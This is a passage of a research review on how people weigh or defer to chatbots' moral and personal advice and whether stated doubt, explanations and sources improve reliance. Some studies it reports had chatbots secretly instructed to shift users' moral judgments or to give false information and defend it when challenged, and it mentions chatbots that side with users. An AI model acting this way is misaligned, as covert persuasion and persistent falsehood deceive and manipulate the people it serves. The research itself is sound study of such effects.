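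The idea that tone should fit the situation is plausible, since few people would want emojis in advice about turning off a relative's life support. But the experiment combined two tones, two levels of severity and two kinds of advice. That left about 56 people in each of the eight groups, which makes it hard to estimate effects that depend on a combination of conditions. The participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated, and had known the chatbot for only a few minutes.

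### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons for it

People can agree with an adviser's recommendation or with its reasons for it. Park and colleagues separated the two in their November 2026 study of 121 people in the US and UK. Participants first rated how similar they were to each of the people described in a standard 21-item questionnaire. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much each participant valued things like achievement, security, and benevolence (caring for people close to them).

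Park and colleagues illustrate the design with a parent deciding whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. If the parent puts benevolence above achievement in the questionnaire, the researchers treat keeping the family time as the choice that fits the parent's values. The three advisers would reply as follows. The last column shows how often participants chose each adviser across the eight dilemmas they actually read.

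| What the adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Decision only | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |
| Reasons only | Take the promotion | The money lets you care for your children in the long run | 40% |

The eight dilemmas included whether to attend a friend's 30th birthday party or prepare for a presentation, whether to let a boss pay for dinner, and whether to leave a career in finance for an art residency. GPT-5.5 wrote the replies, each two or three sentences long. After reading all three replies to a dilemma, participants had to choose the one adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

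The adviser that shared only the participant's reasons was 8.3 percentage points ahead of the one that shared both the reasons and the decision (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7), and 10.1 points ahead of the one that shared only the decision (3.9 to 16.2). Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to the option they lean towards if the argument for it appeals to their values.

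A simpler explanation is that the "opposite" recommendation was opposite only to what the questionnaire favoured, because Park and colleagues did not use participants' own decisions to build the advisers. A questionnaire about general values only roughly predicts a particular choice. In one dilemma, a pianist's friend Sarah wants a free performance at her fundraiser, though she pays the other performers. The researchers assumed that participants who put benevolence first would favour playing for free, but many people who care about their friends would charge Sarah a fee.

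This matters because two of the three advisers always made the same recommendation. Suppose participants ignored the reasons and chose any adviser whose recommendation they liked, and that in 60% of cases they liked the option their questionnaire favoured. The two advisers who recommended that option would each be chosen about 30% of the time, and the third would be chosen 40% of the time. Park and colleagues found almost exactly this split. Many people who chose the "opposing" adviser may simply have agreed with its recommendation.

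Comparing the two advisers that made the same recommendation is the fairest test of whether shared reasons matter. The one that also shared the participant's reasons was chosen only 1.9 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Perhaps participants barely noticed that the reasons differed. When other readers checked the replies beforehand, they could usually identify the value behind a single reply, but they rated the difference between two arguments for the same option at only 3.0 out of 5. The study also had no adviser that opposed both the participant's values and the decision those values favoured, so it can't show that shared reasons made the third adviser attractive.

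### Agreement, a second opinion or familiar reasoning

The evidence that people want agreement is the strongest. Myers and Everett found that agreement predicted trust much better than the adviser's moral theory did. Park and colleagues analysed 95 participants' explanations for their favourite adviser. The most common reason, given by 31 of them, was that the adviser matched their views, values or choices. Ten of those 31 had preferred the adviser that supposedly opposed their decision.

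Some participants may still have chosen the adviser that shared only their reasons because they wanted a second opinion. People who ask for advice before making up their minds have reason to hear the best case for each side. But few participants explained that choice in these terms. Of the 95, 18 praised their favourite for being balanced or fair, and only five of those 18 preferred that adviser, while 11 preferred the one that shared only their decision.

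The evidence that people want familiar reasoning is weaker. In the British studies, deontological advisers kept a small advantage in dilemmas about killing after the researchers controlled for agreement, so people care a little about an adviser's principles as well as its conclusions. But the advantage disappeared in the dilemmas about Janet and the guide dog, which are more like everyday requests for advice.

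People may also want a good reason to do what suits them. In Park and colleagues' sample, 88% put concern for others above personal success and power. When a dilemma set these against each other, the adviser that shared only their reasons usually recommended the more self-interested option and justified it as considerate. For example, it told them to skip the friend's birthday party and prepare for work, because caring for a friend should be "honest and sustainable". Participants preferred this adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in those about independence and security. A participant who was already tempted to stay at home could choose this adviser and feel like a good friend. If that is why people liked it, their preference is more like the preference for chatbots that side with the user than a wish for a second opinion.

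### Letting a chatbot act

Park and colleagues then asked participants to imagine using the same advisers for new tasks. Participants did not see any advice on these tasks, so they had to rely on their impressions from the eight dilemmas. This time they could refuse to use any of the advisers.

Participants said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them on six tasks, including apologising to a hurt friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job applicants should advance. Refusals rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. Because the tasks were the same for both roles, the rise probably reflects reluctance to hand over control. When replying to friends who had asked for advice, participants chose to write the message themselves 27% of the time instead of letting an adviser draft it. That figure is harder to compare with the other two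 because the situations were different.

Participants were nearly as reluctant to let a chatbot send a personal message (37%) as to let it make decisions about charity, job applicants or online posts (40%). But in most cases they were willing to let one of the advisers act, even when the task was writing and sending an apology. They might have been less willing if a real friend had been waiting for the apology. 87% of participants used chatbots at least a few times a week, so people who use them less may refuse more often.

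People who were willing to let an adviser act divided their choices almost evenly among the three, so an adviser's values seemed to matter little to them. Across all the new tasks, the adviser that shared both the user's decision and reasons gained 12.9 points relative to the one that shared only the reasons, which erased the latter's earlier lead. Park and colleagues propose that people pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it will make them on their behalf. This doesn't fit the details well, because the adviser that shared both led by 6.7 points for consulting and 8.9 for drafting, but only 1.6 for acting, where the user has the least control. None of these leads was statistically significant. Participants had also switched from reading actual replies to guessing at future ones, which could by itself have changed their preferences.

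People with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse help. Participants refused to consult any adviser 5% of the time in the third of the sample with the weakest priorities and 17% in the third with the strongest. For drafting, the refusal rates were 16% and 41%. Someone who knows that she puts loyalty above success may feel less need to ask for help. Zheng and colleagues found that more religious Americans seek moral advice from chatbots more often. This need not conflict with the result above, because even if religious people have firm values, they may not rank one far above another. Much of their advice-seeking also reflected a general habit of consulting others.

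People may object less to an AI that checks whether others have followed moral rules than to one that makes moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people said how much they would prefer an AI to a human in one of these roles. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making decisions. Participants who considered compliance were more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). Those who considered decisions were more likely to say that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective and complex (52% against 33%). Writing an apology to a friend is much closer to making moral decisions than to checking compliance, because the writer has to decide what was wrong and how much of it to admit.

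## Whether people weigh the reasons or follow the answer

People who change their minds after reading a chatbot's advice may have found its reasons convincing, or they may have adopted its view just because the chatbot recommended it, without weighing its reasons. When the view is a moral one, philosophers call the second response moral deference, and many of them think there is something wrong with it even when the adviser is right.

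### The objection to moral deference

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) writes that nobody minds if someone takes a trusted friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd if they do the same on whether it is wrong to eat meat. People expect them to make up their own mind about that. But a friend who knows the answer would be giving them knowledge, so philosophers have to explain what is wrong with accepting it.

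Hills's explanation is that the laptop seller would gain knowledge without moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to explain why in her own words and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. If ChatGPT tells the seller to keep her promise to her uncle and she obeys without thinking about why, she may be no better prepared next month, when a dealer offers more for the old car she has promised a neighbour. People learn to explain and judge such cases through practice, and an adviser usually can't pass on these abilities by stating a conclusion.

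Hills also thinks that deference reduces an action's moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Robert Howell, another philosopher whose work Hills discusses, is more concerned about character. The seller might accept that she should keep her promise and still feel no inclination to keep it, because her new belief is unconnected to her feelings or her other moral views. Hills replies that moral beliefs reached by intuition can be just as isolated, and that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards a more connected set of beliefs.

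### When deferring is sensible

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. Sliwa discusses a case from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), in which Eleanor accepts a reliable friend's view that eating meat is wrong instead of thinking further about it. Sliwa agrees that this is troubling, but attributes the problem to the topic, which is so controversial that Eleanor can't reasonably expect anyone to be a reliable guide to it.

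Sliwa finds nothing troubling in more ordinary cases. For example, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer than the bride's, to pay more towards the wedding, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. This is sensible because the couple's interests may bias them, and because the friend may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. The laptop seller could give the same reasons for asking someone else. She will make $100 if she decides that she may break her promise to her uncle, so an adviser with no stake in the sale might judge better.

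Hills accepts part of this. She says deference is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable, for instance for adults who have good reason to think their own judgment is badly biased. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly accepts that relying on an adviser gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that they would do better to ignore a reliable adviser.

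These defences of deference all require a reliable adviser. Landes and colleagues consider it especially inappropriate to defer to an LLM, because it produces likely sequences of words and has no commitment to the truth. That reason is not enough, because thermometers have no commitment to the truth either, and people sensibly rely on them because they have a good record. Chatbots would need a good record too, and their inconsistent moral advice is a reason to check whether they have one. Someone who defers sensibly would therefore trust a chatbot less after seeing it give bad advice.

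### The same advice from ChatGPT and a philosopher

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK to test how LLM advice changes people's minds. GPT-4o wrote all the advice. In the first experiment, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop sale and whether to miss a birthday party to see a favourite band. For each dilemma, they read four sentences of advice and then used the slider, from −50 (egoistic) to +50 (altruistic), to mark what should be done. Some participants got only egoistic advice and others only altruistic advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT-4o or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

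The egoistic advice on the laptop mentioned what the seller could do with an extra $100 and said her uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice said keeping her word would build trust and bring her more joy than the money. Across the six dilemmas, people who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. Nobody answered before reading the advice, so this difference between groups doesn't show how much any one person's answer changed.

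The effect of the advice did not differ significantly depending on whether the label named ChatGPT or the philosopher. The estimated difference was about 2 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the advice could have been up to 13 points more effective under one label or up to 9 points more effective under the other. Those differences are large relative to the overall effect of 13 points, so either adviser could still have had a substantial advantage.

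Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. Their ratings of the advice itself did not depend on the label. If people had deferred to the adviser they respected more, the philosopher should have had more influence, but this experiment found no sign that he did.

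### A chatbot that had just talked nonsense

The second experiment tested whether a chatbot's track record affects its influence. Landes and colleagues had 490 people judge either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, then introduced them to "AdviceAI", which they described as an experimental chatbot that needed testing. It was really GPT-4o with one of two sets of instructions. Each participant asked it two questions about problems someone might face, read its answers, and then read its advice on another dilemma.

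AdviceAI gave useful answers to half the participants and often absurd advice to the rest. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful chatbot's advice at 38.0 on average and the absurd one's at −33.4.

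All participants then returned to their original dilemma and read one of the sensible passages from the first experiment, believing AdviceAI had just written it. The table shows the average shift in their judgments, calculated from the researchers' regression.

| Final advice | After a useful chatbot | After an absurd chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 6.2 points more altruistic | 11.5 points more altruistic |
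| Egoistic | 17.6 points more egoistic | 17.6 points more egoistic |

People who read the useful chatbot's altruistic advice therefore differed by about 24 points from those who read its egoistic advice (6.2 + 17.6). For the absurd chatbot, the gap was 29 points. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.30), which alone does not show that the chatbots were equally persuasive. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point advantage for the absurd chatbot to a disadvantage of about 5 points, so talking nonsense probably reduced its influence by about a fifth at most. This is much stronger evidence than the first experiment provides about labels.

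At the end, participants who had seen the absurd answers rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy than the others did and said they were less willing to follow its advice. Yet its advice had just moved them at least as far on average. Anyone judging by these ratings would have wrongly expected them to be less open to influence.

One weakness of the experiment is that people who had seen the absurd answers may have decided that AdviceAI had started working properly. The final advice was sensible in both groups, and after reading it, these people raised their average rating of the chatbot's quality to 0.6. Their conclusion would have been reasonable, since they believed they were helping to improve a prototype. The useful chatbot still scored 30.5, so the difference in opinion remained large, but it was much smaller than before.

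Absurd advice is also easy to spot. Users can see that potted plants won't make teammates work harder, so they can ignore that answer and still accept a later one that makes sense. Advice that sounds wise but turns out badly would better test whether people learn from a chatbot's track record, but they might need weeks to find out that it was bad.

The size of the effect probably doesn't apply to moral advice in general either. The researchers chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas because advice attributed to ChatGPT had affected people's judgments of them in the first experiment. The advice had no significant effect on judgments of three of the original six dilemmas.

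Egoistic advice moved people further than altruistic advice, even though participants trusted the chatbot less when it gave egoistic advice. The scale may explain why trust and influence again seem to diverge. In the third experiment, people started at about +25 on average, which left 75 points of room to become more egoistic but only 25 to become more altruistic.

### Good, absent and absurd reasons

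People who ignore a chatbot's record might still be responding well to its advice. If they weigh the reasons for themselves, it doesn't matter much who offers them, since an unreliable adviser can still make a good point. Landes and colleagues therefore varied only the reasons given for the advice in their third experiment, with 663 people. Everyone used the helpful version of AdviceAI, which always recommended the egoistic option.

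| Justification for selling the laptop online | Average change in judgment |
|---|---|
| Good reasons: the same passage as before | About 10 points more egoistic |
| No reasons: a recommendation, then the facts of the dilemma restated | 6.9 points more egoistic |
| Absurd reasons: laptops may become sentient, and aliens watch for fair laptop sales | 6.9 points more altruistic |

Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice without any. People who read absurd reasons moved away from the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

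Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot one answer at a time. In their view, readers check the advice for anything obviously wrong and then give some weight to the recommendation itself, as someone might glance at code from an LLM and try running it. The researchers consider this "seems good enough" approach inadequate for moral questions. It also fails Sliwa's test for sensible deference if people take little account of how reliable the adviser has been, as in the second experiment.

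The influence was small, however. The groups that read good reasons or no reasons moved about a tenth of the way from their starting point to the egoistic end of the scale. By comparison, when people make numerical estimates, they typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when the adviser seems to be a poor one.

Participants' own accounts differed from their behaviour. Those who read good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although their answers did not change significantly more. Participants tended to say that AdviceAI had not affected their answer and to deny that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change it. People in the trolley experiment similarly underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them.

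### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, independently reached a similar result. They gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing someone to save others, along with advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Some of the advice included a short argument and some did not. Participants accepted the advice about as readily without an argument as with one, for both advisers.

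The result was the same for the human adviser, so it can't be due to a special faith in machines. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who can't decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five finds both options terrible. A recommendation lets her stop deliberating, even if it contains no argument. On this view, chatbots worsen an existing problem by providing advice on almost anything at any time. The researchers conclude that users may need ethical education as well as an understanding of the technology.

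This explanation fits Ikeda's finding that people who struggle with decisions were more likely to be swayed by ChatGPT. It fits the absurd laptop advice less well. If people only wanted permission to stop thinking, a recommendation supported by aliens would provide it, but participants moved away from the recommendation. Perhaps people want an escape they can take seriously. Also, few people would be desperate to escape a decision about $100.

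Krügel and colleagues released the experiment in 2025 as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. The published title is more cautious, saying only that the advice "can still influence" judgments.

### Other explanations

Both teams found no significant difference between advice with reasons and advice without them. Both suggest that the reasons were not what persuaded people, but there are several other possible explanations for this result.

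First, the reasons may have had an effect too small for the experiments to detect. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, advice with good reasons moved people about 3 points further than advice without reasons. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7 points, so the reasons could have added nothing or doubled the 7-point effect of the bare recommendation. Results also varied between samples. The same egoistic advice with good reasons moved people 17.6 points in the second experiment and about 10 in the third.

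The "good" reasons may also have been weak. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the egoistic advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. The argument in the laptop case was that an extra $100 could be useful, which the seller presumably already knew. A reader could weigh that argument carefully, find that it adds little, and change their judgment no more than someone who never saw it. Landes and colleagues used only egoistic advice in the third experiment, so they did not test whether the more highly rated arguments for keeping a promise would have made a difference.

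The advice without reasons still included details that could serve as reasons. To match the length of the other passages, it repeated that the uncle would pay $200 and an online buyer might pay $300, and the extra $100 is the main reason to break the promise. It also described the uncle's side of the bargain as a proposed "financial transaction", which makes it sound less like a promise between relatives. Participants already knew all this from reading the dilemma, but repeating it could still have drawn their attention to the money.

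People may also supply their own reasons. A seller who reads only "sell it online" may remember that her rent is due, in which case she is not simply deferring to the advice. Reasons are even easier to supply in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, because the main arguments on each side are obvious and a short justification can only repeat one of them.

The finding that the advice backfired is also ambiguous. It shows that people read the justification, but they may have only checked it for signs of a malfunction, or they may have weighed it as an argument and taken the lack of any better reason as evidence for keeping the promise.

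Other research supports the narrower claim that people respond more to what advice recommends than to who gives it. In an experiment reported in *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), participants read advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants showed no general preference for either and were guided by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it. Wolff interprets advice as a mental shortcut that saves effort. However, people may also call advice helpful because they have decided to follow it, so the link between finding advice helpful and following it doesn't establish that they took a shortcut.

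Participants in Park and colleagues' study most often chose an adviser that argued from values they held, but agreeing with the adviser's reasons made little difference to their choice when the recommendation was the same. The study measured which adviser people would want to ask, not whether the advice changed their minds.

Hills's account of understanding suggests a more direct test. After the seller has read ChatGPT's advice about the laptop, researchers could ask her about a similar case involving a used car and have her explain her answer. They could also change a fact, such as whether she had agreed to a price with the buyer or only mentioned one. If she had weighed the reasons for keeping her promise, she should be able to apply them to the car and recognise that the changed fact matters. If she had only adopted the answer, she would probably find this harder. Landes and colleagues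 asked participants whether the reasons had made them rethink, but people's reports of their own reasoning have been unreliable throughout these experiments.

### How long the change lasts

Psychologists often distinguish persuasion that comes from thinking about the issue from persuasion that comes from surface cues, such as an adviser's apparent authority. Landes and colleagues suspect the changes they observed would be short-lived, because people seemed to be responding to such cues. They did not contact participants again to check.

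*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

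Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. Their average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For acts where it had urged strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to those figures. Ratings of the other four acts did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, although only one had changed their moral judgments.

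These results are difficult to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without persuasion, so this tendency would look like the chatbot's influence. It would not show up in the average for the other four acts, because rises in low ratings would cancel out falls in high ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would be a simpler remedy.

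If the changes were real, they still might not have involved much understanding. Participants also said how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and the chatbot had a limited and inconsistent influence on those answers. Someone convinced that favouring a relative is less wrong than she thought would usually want a lighter punishment for it. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that people judge punishment partly on other grounds. But the pattern is also consistent with Howell's objection, because participants may have accepted a new moral judgment without connecting it to their other beliefs.

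## Whether explanations, sources and stated uncertainty correct reliance

People often follow a chatbot without being persuaded by its reasons, so researchers have looked for ways to make them rely on it more carefully. Many of the proposals are called transparency, which can mean telling users that the adviser is an AI, giving reasons for an answer, citing sources, or stating how uncertain the answer is. Telling people that moral advice came from ChatGPT does not remove its influence. Researchers have tested the other three measures mainly on questions with known answers.

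### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. One group had no AI. The others read answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a chatbot attached to a search engine, and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only answers that expressed no doubt. For others, a random half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the internet.

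People who saw only plain answers agreed with 81% of them. Agreement was significantly lower in the first-person group, at 75%, but not in the impersonal group, at 78%. Accuracy was 64% with plain answers and 73% in the first-person group, about the same as the 74% among people without the AI. People without the AI reported searching the internet themselves for 93% of questions, compared with 19% among people who saw plain answers. Much of the harm from the wrong answers may therefore have come from discouraging people from looking things up.

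The table compares plain and doubtful answers within the two groups that saw both.

| Type of doubt | Agreed with right answers (plain → doubtful) | Agreed with wrong answers (plain → doubtful) |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |

Both phrasings reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, but people still accepted about half the wrong answers that came with a warning. These figures are rough because the breakdown was exploratory. Kim and colleagues excluded 38% of respondents for failing quality checks, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users.

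When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less willing to use it in future (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5), but their ratings of its trustworthiness barely changed (3.86 against 3.90). A survey of perceived trustworthiness alone would therefore not have detected the change in reliance.

The wording an answer uses to express confidence or doubt can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I am sure it's". Expressing doubt had a much smaller effect in the medical experiment, perhaps because a detailed and fluent answer followed the opening phrase.

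### Less reliance without better decisions

A warning can reduce over-reliance without helping anyone decide better. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A warning makes users less likely to follow its answers, whether they are right or wrong:

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 60) | 54 | 48 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 40) | 32 | 26 |
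| All answers followed | 86 | 74 |
| Questions the user gets right | 54 + 8 = 62 | 48 + 14 = 62 |

Users follow six fewer wrong answers, which looks like progress, but they also reject six more right ones. In general,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × w − p × r

where p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, w is the fall in how often people follow wrong answers, and r is the fall in how often they follow right ones. Here that gives 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.

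In the medical experiment, impersonal doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and with right answers by about 12. At those rates, impersonal doubt improves users' accuracy only if fewer than about 57% of the answers it accompanies are right. For first-person doubt, the threshold is about 74%. If a chatbot that was right 90% of the time expressed impersonal doubt about every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about 9 percentage points. Doubt is therefore most useful when a chatbot expresses it mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong, and indiscriminate doubt does more harm as chatbots improve.

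Bo and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested three interventions on their logic and jellybean questions. One was a standing disclaimer that told users to verify the advice, another highlighted the words where GPT-4o's uncertainty was highest, and the third gave the reasoning but left users to work out the answer. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on good advice too. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between their own answer and the model's, and only on the logic questions. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

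The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That slightly understates how well warnings work, since the disclaimer was the most successful of the three devices.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, 308 Americans each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional LLM that was right half the time. GPT-4o wrote Theta's explanations, and the AI search engine Perplexity supplied its links.

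The table's first two columns of figures show how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two show how many questions participants would get right overall if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and they responded to its answers the same way.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | User accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | User accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
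|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with Theta's answers more often when those answers were wrong, if they came without explanations or sources. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, so they increased over-reliance but would still improve accuracy unless Theta was wrong most of the time. Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

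The sources behind these benefits were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, 37% of people who opened a source got the question right, versus 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them. Most people who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer. The gap between the two groups may partly reflect that more careful people were more likely to open a source.

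Sources also increased people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants said they found an answer more credible simply because it had links. Fabricated or irrelevant links could therefore increase over-reliance, especially among people who don't open them.

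Outside experiments, users may have few links to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and three other chatbots, up to October 2025. Among answers containing a claim or recommendation that users could check, about 32% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address, although some links that users saw may be missing from the records.

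Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 29% of their replies. Answers that expressed uncertainty were slightly more likely to prompt requests for support than disagreement. This is only a correlation, and the records don't include cases where someone looked up the answer elsewhere without mentioning it.

### Contradictions that users can see

Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use GPT-4o to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One noticed that it had given two different years for the debut of Tesla's first car, questioned it further and reached the right answer.

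Contradictions were rarer in the Theta experiment, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. One response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Differences between the questions could partly explain this gap, because the researchers did not add or remove contradictions themselves.

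Asking ChatGPT to explain itself did not help much either. The 16 participants repeated their questions after seeing suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept their original answers in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but repeated answers are weak evidence when a model makes the same mistake consistently.

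### What models know and what users think they know

An LLM can only express doubt usefully if there is some way to tell which of its answers are doubtful. It assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these contain information that its prose often leaves out. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap with 301 Americans and answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read an answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

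The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% sure of a set of answers and only 60% are right, they are overconfident by 30 points. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When one GPT-3.5 answer was right and another was wrong, the model gave the right one a higher probability 75% of the time. People who had read its usual explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were also less well calibrated than the models, and mostly overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

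Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that companies may encourage long explanations by training models on users' preferences, since people like detailed answers. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it may tend to continue with text that supports it.

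When the researchers looked only at cases where the stated doubt matched the model's probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they usually had no better answer to give. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

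Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance that help explain this. In these models, reliance depends on how likely the user thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right without it, and what is at stake. Stated uncertainty may correct her view of the system, but it can't give her the knowledge she needs to do better on her own.

### Signs of over-reliance

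Another approach is to watch for careless use and intervene only when it happens. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people, recruited through two universities, clicked, scrolled and typed while working with a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and stand by it when challenged. They measured over-reliance mainly by how many of these errors remained in people's work.

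They found five patterns:

- People who over-relied more copied and pasted five or six times a minute while planning the trip, usually without editing. Others did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- People who over-relied less often began by reading the task carefully before they consulted the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, people who over-relied more returned to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then made their own ranking.
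- People who over-relied more moved large blocks of text, while others made small corrections to particular words and sentences.
- Some people who over-relied hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then gave in. One participant explained his or her disagreement to the chatbot, "and it convinced me".

The last pattern came from only nine people, but it is important because asking questions usually looks like careful use. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may sense a problem but not check it elsewhere. Copying is a less informative sign, since anyone who pastes a passage containing an error will keep the error unless they edit it. The 15-minute limits may also have made people rush.

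Liu and colleagues propose adding checks to the interface that appear when a user shows these patterns. For example, the interface could highlight names and numbers in pasted text, ask users to restate the task before their first prompt, or respond to repeated questions with questions of its own. They did not test these checks and say they have too little data to build a tool that detects the patterns reliably.

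Someone asking about a broken promise leaves fewer traces of this kind. A program could detect that she pasted an apology ChatGPT wrote for her into a message and sent it unedited, but not whether she did so because it expressed exactly what she meant.

### What carries over to ethical questions

When researchers added reasons to moral advice, its influence changed little. There appears to be no published experiment on whether citations or stated uncertainty improve how people rely on moral or personal advice. Experiments with factual questions suggest what might happen, but some of their results depend on the questions having known correct answers.

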